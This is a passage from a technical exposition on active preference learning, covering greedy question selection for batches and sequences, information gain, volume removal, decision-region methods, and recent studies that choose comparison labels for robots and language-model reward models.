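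In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu tested whether it helps to explain what the robot is unsure about. Twelve participants taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee near a laptop and a person by answering ten questions for each of two tasks. In some conditions, the robot's initial belief was deliberately uncertain about the feature that earlier demonstrations had neglected, such as the distance to the laptop. In some, it also named this feature and asked participants to focus on it.

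Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together than separately. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and participants reported a lower workload. However, participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. In practice, it would have to identify the feature itself and could be wrong.

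Answering questions was also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand. On a standard workload scale, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions with explanations and 31.7 for a separate group who gave demonstrations. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

Focusing on one feature is limiting because a robot also needs to learn how the person weighs that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that used explanations learned quickly at first, but their performance later declined because the answers contained no information about these trade-offs.

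## Choosing several questions: batches and sequences

The greedy guarantee covers a single question, but a robot can often ask several. Researchers call three procedures "greedy": adding options to one question, adding questions to a batch that the person answers all at once, and choosing each new question after hearing the last answer. A guarantee for any of the three requires an objective with diminishing returns, and that objective is different for each procedure.

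This section introduces two objectives. Information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the reward, in bits. Volume removal is the total probability of the reward candidates that the robot expects an answer to rule out.

| What the robot adds at each step | Objective with diminishing returns | Objective without them |
|---|---|---|
| An option to one question | EUS, if answers are noiseless | EPU |
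| A question to a batch | Information gain, if answers are independent given the reward | EVOI |
| The next question after each answer | Volume removal | Information gain, EVOI |

### Information gain in a batch

Batches make sense when answers are slow to arrive, as when annotators label comparisons for a language model. Let S be a batch of questions, X_S the person's answers to them, and R her reward function. The information gain of the batch is

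I(S) = H(X_S) − H(X_S | R)

The first term is the entropy of the answers. The second is the part of it that would remain if the robot knew her reward function, which comes from her errors. Suppose the errors on different questions are independent, so that once the reward is fixed, one answer says nothing about another. The second term is then a sum with one entry per question, and adding a question j to the batch gains

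gain(j, S) = H(X_j | X_S) − H(X_j | R)

Here H(X_j | X_S) is the robot's average uncertainty about answer j when it already has the other answers. More answers cannot raise this average, so the first term never grows as the batch gets larger. The second term doesn't depend on the batch, and information gain is therefore submodular. It is also monotone, because knowing the reward function reduces the robot's uncertainty about answer j at least as much as knowing the other answers does. The greedy theorem then applies, so a greedy batch of m questions provides at least a fraction 1 − ((m−1)/m)^m of the information that the best batch of m provides.

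In the running example, "r1 or r2?", "r1 or r3?" and "r1 or r4?" are worth one bit each. Any two of them identify the reward, so the third adds nothing. If the person errs 10% of the time, a first halving question yields 0.53 bits. Repeating it adds only 0.21 bits, while a different halving question adds another 0.53. A robot that took the questions with the highest individual scores could therefore fill its batch with near copies of the same question.

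The proof fails if the errors have a common cause. Suppose that, with probability one half, the software swaps the two answer buttons for the whole batch without the person noticing. Her answer to "A or B?" alone then carries no information about her reward, and neither does her answer to a control question whose correct answer the robot already knows. With both answers, the robot can work out whether the buttons were swapped and which option she meant to choose. The control question therefore raises the information gained from "A or B?" from zero to one bit.

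### The log-determinant criterion

A related criterion is easier to compute when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the machine is unsure of the weights. A question compares two options, and a vector g lists how far they differ on each feature. The machine keeps a matrix V that records how much it knows about each combination of weights. Every question adds the matrix gg′ to V, where g′ is g written as a row. The criterion scores a batch by the resulting increase in log det V. By a standard identity for determinants, one more question gains

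log(1 + g′V⁻¹g)

The quantity g′V⁻¹g measures the machine's remaining uncertainty in the direction g. Adding questions to the batch never increases this uncertainty, so the gain has diminishing returns. The gain is also never negative. For example, if there are two features and V starts as the identity matrix, a question about the first feature alone, with g = (1, 0), gains log 2, or 0.69. Asking it again gains log 1.5, or 0.41, while a question about the second feature alone still gains 0.69.

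If each answer were a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1, half of this score would be exactly the information gain in nats. V would depend on which questions the machine asks but not on the answers, so waiting for each answer would not change the machine's choices, and the greedy guarantee would cover both batches and sequences. In a real comparison, the person only picks one of two options, so the criterion is an approximation.

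Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, 2026) use the criterion to train language models that must satisfy several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Labelling a pair of responses under every objective is expensive, so their method, OGC-DPO, treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question. The vector g is the direction in which the label would move the model's parameters, multiplied by the gap between the model's current preference and an estimate of the label. Each objective has its own matrix V, so a pair can be redundant for helpfulness and still useful for harmlessness.

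This differs from choosing the most uncertain labels. If the model and the estimate both give the first response a 50% chance of being better, the label is as uncertain as it can be, but g is zero. Pairs whose estimates differ widely between objectives tend to score highly. For example, if the estimates are 90% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness, the model's preference must differ from at least one of them by at least 35 percentage points. Some other methods discard such pairs as noise, but when Vu and colleagues excluded them, the average reward fell in all nine of their tests.

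The tests covered three language models and three datasets, which had two, four and five objectives. Each method used 1,800 labels over six rounds, and OGC-DPO chose its first round at random. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in every test. These are the results for PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset with two objectives. APO and ActiveDPO are earlier active methods.

| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
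|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

Both earlier methods did worse than random selection for all three models. This may be partly because they labelled each chosen pair under both objectives, which gave them 150 pairs per round, while random selection spread its 300 labels over almost 300 pairs. The differences were small on the other two datasets. With five objectives, for instance, Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.55 with OGC-DPO and 69.46 with random selection, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. Reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the results don't show how the method works with human annotators.

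In every round after the random first one, the greedy theorem guarantees at least 63% of the best possible increase in coverage. Vu and colleagues point out that coverage is only a criterion for selecting labels, and that the theorem does not guarantee how well the trained model performs. Coverage also depends on the estimated labels, which may be wrong.

### Useless answers that are decisive together

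Unlike information gain, the EVOI of a batch can have increasing returns. In the running example, "r1 or r4?" is worth nothing by itself. It adds 0.5 points to a batch that contains "r1 or r2?" and 4 points to one that contains "r1 or r3?".

Two questions can even settle a decision together when neither is of any use alone. Suppose a household robot must arrange beds for two guests, each equally likely to get up early or late. Sharing a room works only if their habits match, and separate rooms work only if they don't. A third plan, putting both guests in the lounge, is tolerable either way.

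| Plan | Both early | Only the first early | Only the second early | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared room | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Separate rooms | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Lounge | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the robot asks nothing, it chooses the lounge, which is worth 12. If it learns only that the first guest gets up early, the other two plans are still worth 10 on average, so it stays with the lounge. The same happens if it learns only about the second guest. If it learns about both, it can always choose a plan worth 20, so the batch has an EVOI of 8 although each question alone has an EVOI of 0.

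A greedy robot that maximises EVOI assigns no value to either question on its own. If it can ask two questions and two others are worth 0.1 points each, it will ask those and gain perhaps 0.2 of the 8 points available. So greedy selection by EVOI cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best batch's value. A robot that maximises information gain would value the two questions about the guests at one bit each, but it would value a question about a guest's favourite colour just as highly if two colours were equally likely.

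One way to recover a guarantee is to replace the batch with a single choice from a longer list of policies. A batch of m questions with k answers each has at most k^m combinations of answers, so it counts as a single question with k^m answers. If the person makes no errors, a choice among k^m well-chosen policies is worth at least as much as the batch. Two yes-or-no questions can be replaced by a choice among four policies, and the usual guarantee holds when that choice is built greedily. In the guest example, two policies are enough because the robot can ask whether the guests would rather share a room. But matching ten yes-or-no questions may take 1,024 policies, which is too many for a person to compare.

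The robot also can't always replace each question in the batch with a choice between two policies without losing value. Suppose there are four equally likely reward candidates, each with a specialist policy that is worth 20 under it and nothing under the others. If ties go to the policy listed first, a choice between any two specialists separates only one candidate from the other three. Two such questions raise the expected value to 15, whereas two questions that each halve the remaining candidates raise it to 20. Cohn and colleagues solve this by making each option a set of policies and asking which set contains the person's favourite.

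### Choosing after each answer

A robot that hears each answer before asking the next question can use earlier answers to choose that question. Golovin and Krause (2011) extended diminishing returns to this setting. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a question never rises as more answers come in, whatever those answers are. If the expected gains are also never negative, choosing the question with the largest expected gain at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best adaptive strategy with the same number of questions.

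The proof resembles the one for sets. If the robot started the best m-question strategy from the beginning at any point in the conversation, the expected gains from that strategy's questions would add up to at least the remaining gap to the optimum. By adaptive submodularity, none of those questions would have a larger expected gain later than it has now. So the best next question closes, on average, at least 1/m of the gap.

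Volume removal has this property and information gain does not. The table applies both to the question "Is it r1?" in the running example.

| Expected gain from "Is it r1?" | Before any answer | After learning "r1 or r2" | After learning "r3 or r4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

After the robot learns that the reward is r1 or r2, the question splits the remaining candidates evenly, so its information gain rises from 0.81 bits to 1. Averaged over the two possible answers to the earlier question, the gain falls to 0.5 bits, which is why information gain has diminishing returns for a batch. But once the robot has heard the answer, the average no longer applies. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about its own criterion, and adds that greedy selection by information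 gain can perform far worse than any constant fraction of the best strategy's performance.

For example, suppose a person has detailed views on one of 16 subjects, all equally likely. Asking which subject it is yields 4 bits. Asking for her views on a particular subject yields 32 bits if it is the right one and a blank answer otherwise, or about 2.3 bits on average. The robot can also ask unrelated questions worth 5 bits each. A greedy robot with two questions picks two unrelated ones and learns 10 bits, while asking for the subject and then for her views on it would yield 36. With more subjects and correspondingly longer views, the greedy robot can learn an arbitrarily small fraction of what the better strategy would yield. If the robot had to choose both questions in advance, the two unrelated ones would be the best pair, so greedy selection fails here only because the better strategy uses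 the first answer to choose the second question.

### Volume removal in practice

Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal in 2017 to learn a robot's reward function from comparisons. Its guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a strategy that removes 63% of the probability with ten questions would satisfy it even if the best strategy removes 99.9%. Removing 63% is equivalent to learning about 1.4 bits, while just two yes-or-no questions that each halve the list remove 75%.

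The criterion has a more serious problem when people make errors. An answer then makes some candidates less likely without eliminating them, and the volume it removes is the resulting loss of probability before rescaling. If the robot predicts answer x with probability P(x), the expected removal is

1 − Σ P(x)², summed over the possible answers x

With two possible answers, this score is highest, at one half, when both are equally likely. If the robot shows the person the same trajectory twice, she has to pick at random, so the question gets the highest score but reveals nothing. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the entropy that comes from the person's own randomness, which leaves zero here. More generally, when two trajectories are similar, the robot is very unsure which is better, but so is the person, so her answer is of little use. Myers and colleagues trace this problem to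 a 2019 paper by Bıyık and others.

They compared both criteria with random selection in simulation. The robot had to learn the reward functions of two people from rankings of six trajectories, without knowing who had given which ranking. The tasks were LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and one in which a Fetch robot put a banana on one of three shelves. On LunarLander, information gain estimated the reward functions significantly better than random selection, even though it lacks the guarantee. Volume removal, which has the guarantee, did worse than random selection. To predict people's rankings equally well, information gain needed about 35% fewer questions than random selection and 60% fewer than volume removal.

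On the Fetch task, the estimated reward functions did not differ significantly in accuracy, although information gain still predicted rankings better. Myers and colleagues suggest that the collection of 351 trajectories may have been too small, or that most of them were informative anyway because they had an extreme value for some feature. In a study with 26 people on the same task, information gain led to faster learning at first, but random selection had almost caught up after 15 rankings. Information gain reduced the number of questions needed by about 10%, compared with about 35% for 24 people on LunarLander.

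### Aiming at the decision

Like information gain, volume removal gives the questions "r1 or r2?" and "r1 or r3?" the same score, although the first is worth more to the robot. The difference matters most if the conversation may end early, because after any two different halving questions the robot knows the reward and earns 20.5 on average, whichever it asked first.

The decision-region method of Javdani and colleagues chooses questions to settle which plan to use, and it has a guarantee for sequences of questions. Each plan's region contains the reward candidates for which that plan is good enough. The method aims to ask as few questions as possible before all the remaining candidates lie in a single region.

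In the running example, a plan covers a candidate if it scores within 1 point of the best plan for that candidate. A then covers r1 and r2, B covers r3 and r4, C covers r1 and r3, and M covers nothing. No single plan covers both members of three pairs: r1 and r4, r2 and r3, and r2 and r4. A question breaks up a pair when the answer eliminates at least one of its members, and the method selects the question expected to break up the most pairs, weighted by probability.

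| Question | Bits | Expected pairs broken up | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it r1 or r2? | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Is it r1 or r3? | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Is it r1 or r4? | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Here, the method ranks the questions in the same order as the EVOI and can stop after the first question. In other problems, every pair of candidates in a group may share a good plan even though the whole group does not, so the method may have to count groups of three or more. The method's objective is adaptive submodular, which Javdani and colleagues use to prove that the expected number of questions is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate.

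The result depends on which plans the designer considers good enough. If only the best plan is good enough, A no longer covers r1, B no longer covers r3, and five pairs have no plan in common. "Is it r1 or r3?" now breaks up 4.5 of these pairs on average and the other two questions break up 4 each, so the method selects a question worth 4.5 points over one worth 8. This is the right choice for a robot that must follow the best plan, because after a yes it can follow C without asking anything else. But the method treats a loss of 1 point the same as a loss of 20, and the EVOI is a better guide for a robot that may get only one answer.

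### Choosing comparisons for language models

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give a different kind of guarantee, on the number of labels needed to train a reward model. They assume a fixed collection of response pairs, a reward that is linear in known features, and a logistic answer model. The margin of a pair is the difference between the rewards of its two responses. The goal is to get the sign of every margin right, so that the reward model gives the better response in each pair a higher reward.

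Common criteria, including the log-determinant, direct labels to wherever the estimates are most uncertain. Zhao and Jun argue that the location of the confidence interval matters as well as its width. Suppose one pair has a margin somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5, and another has a margin between −0.2 and 0.4. The first interval is much wider, but its sign is already settled. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

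(half the width of the interval) − |estimated margin|

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so the rule asks about the second.

An example with d pairs, each depending on a separate weight, illustrates the greedy rule's advantage over always labelling the most uncertain pair. One pair has a small margin ε, and the rest have a margin of 1. Always labelling the most uncertain pair divides the labels almost equally among the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs once it has settled them, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms.

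The general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm, which calculates in each round how to divide its labels among the pairs. Unlike earlier worst-case guarantees, it depends on the margins in the actual collection and is lower when the collection is easy. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better than the guarantee's main term. The possible gap between the two results is about 30 times wider when the largest margin is 5 than when it is 1.

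Adapting to the answers makes the proof harder here too, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs didn't depend on earlier labels. The algorithm therefore ends by collecting new labels for every comparison it made in the main rounds, and trains the final reward model on only these new labels.

Getting every sign right is also a stricter goal than making a good plan requires. The pairs that take the most labels have nearly equal rewards, so mistakes on them do the least harm.

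Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule predicted preferences more accurately than random selection and four active methods. Selection by the log-determinant did well at first but then stopped improving. Zhao and Jun attribute this to the method ignoring the labels, although their formula for it weights pairs by the current estimate. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins improved accuracy slowly at first but ended close to the greedy rule. The reward model was a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the tests don't cover training a whole network.

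Using information gain with a neural network is difficult because it requires samples from the belief over all the network's parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead keep a Gaussian belief over a small number of directions in parameter space. They update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of representing uncertainty and ran much faster. The method makes information gain practical for larger models, but doesn't provide the missing guarantee for sequences.

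### How many questions active selection saves

Park and Collins used simulated exoskeleton users to compare information gain directly with their own method, Boundary Lookahead, whose criterion has a narrower target. In one test, random selection took 958 comparisons to reach 10% error, information gain took 563, and Boundary Lookahead took 413, based on learning curves averaged over 30 simulated users. At two minutes per comparison, the 545 fewer comparisons that Boundary Lookahead needed than random selection would save a person about 18 hours.

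Boundary Lookahead first collects a set of control policies whose comparison with the current one is still hard to predict. For each possible question, it then simulates the answer, updates the robot's beliefs and measures how much would remain to be learned about that set. It asks the question expected to leave the least to learn. The choice therefore depends on what an answer would reveal about other comparisons as well as the one the person makes. The simulation also accounts for the robot's uncertainty about how a control policy will affect the user, since a question that looks informative may produce a different experience from the one the robot predicted.

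Information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes that might matter to the user increased. At the highest number tested, it needed more comparisons than random selection, while Boundary Lookahead still needed fewer. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, information gain tends to select comparisons in regions with little data, where reward models disagree only because they extrapolate differently. Information gain also did worse than random selection at predicting the easiest preferences, those with a large difference in reward.

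Most of the 413 comparisons went into resolving pairs with small differences in reward. On a test set without such pairs, Boundary Lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons. Its lead over information gain also mattered less for choosing a plan than for predicting preferences. When the robot had to find the best control policy after 1,000 comparisons, the two methods did about equally well. Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins reused the learned reward under 210 restrictions on the controls, because the robot then had to know what the user would want when her favourite policy was unavailable.
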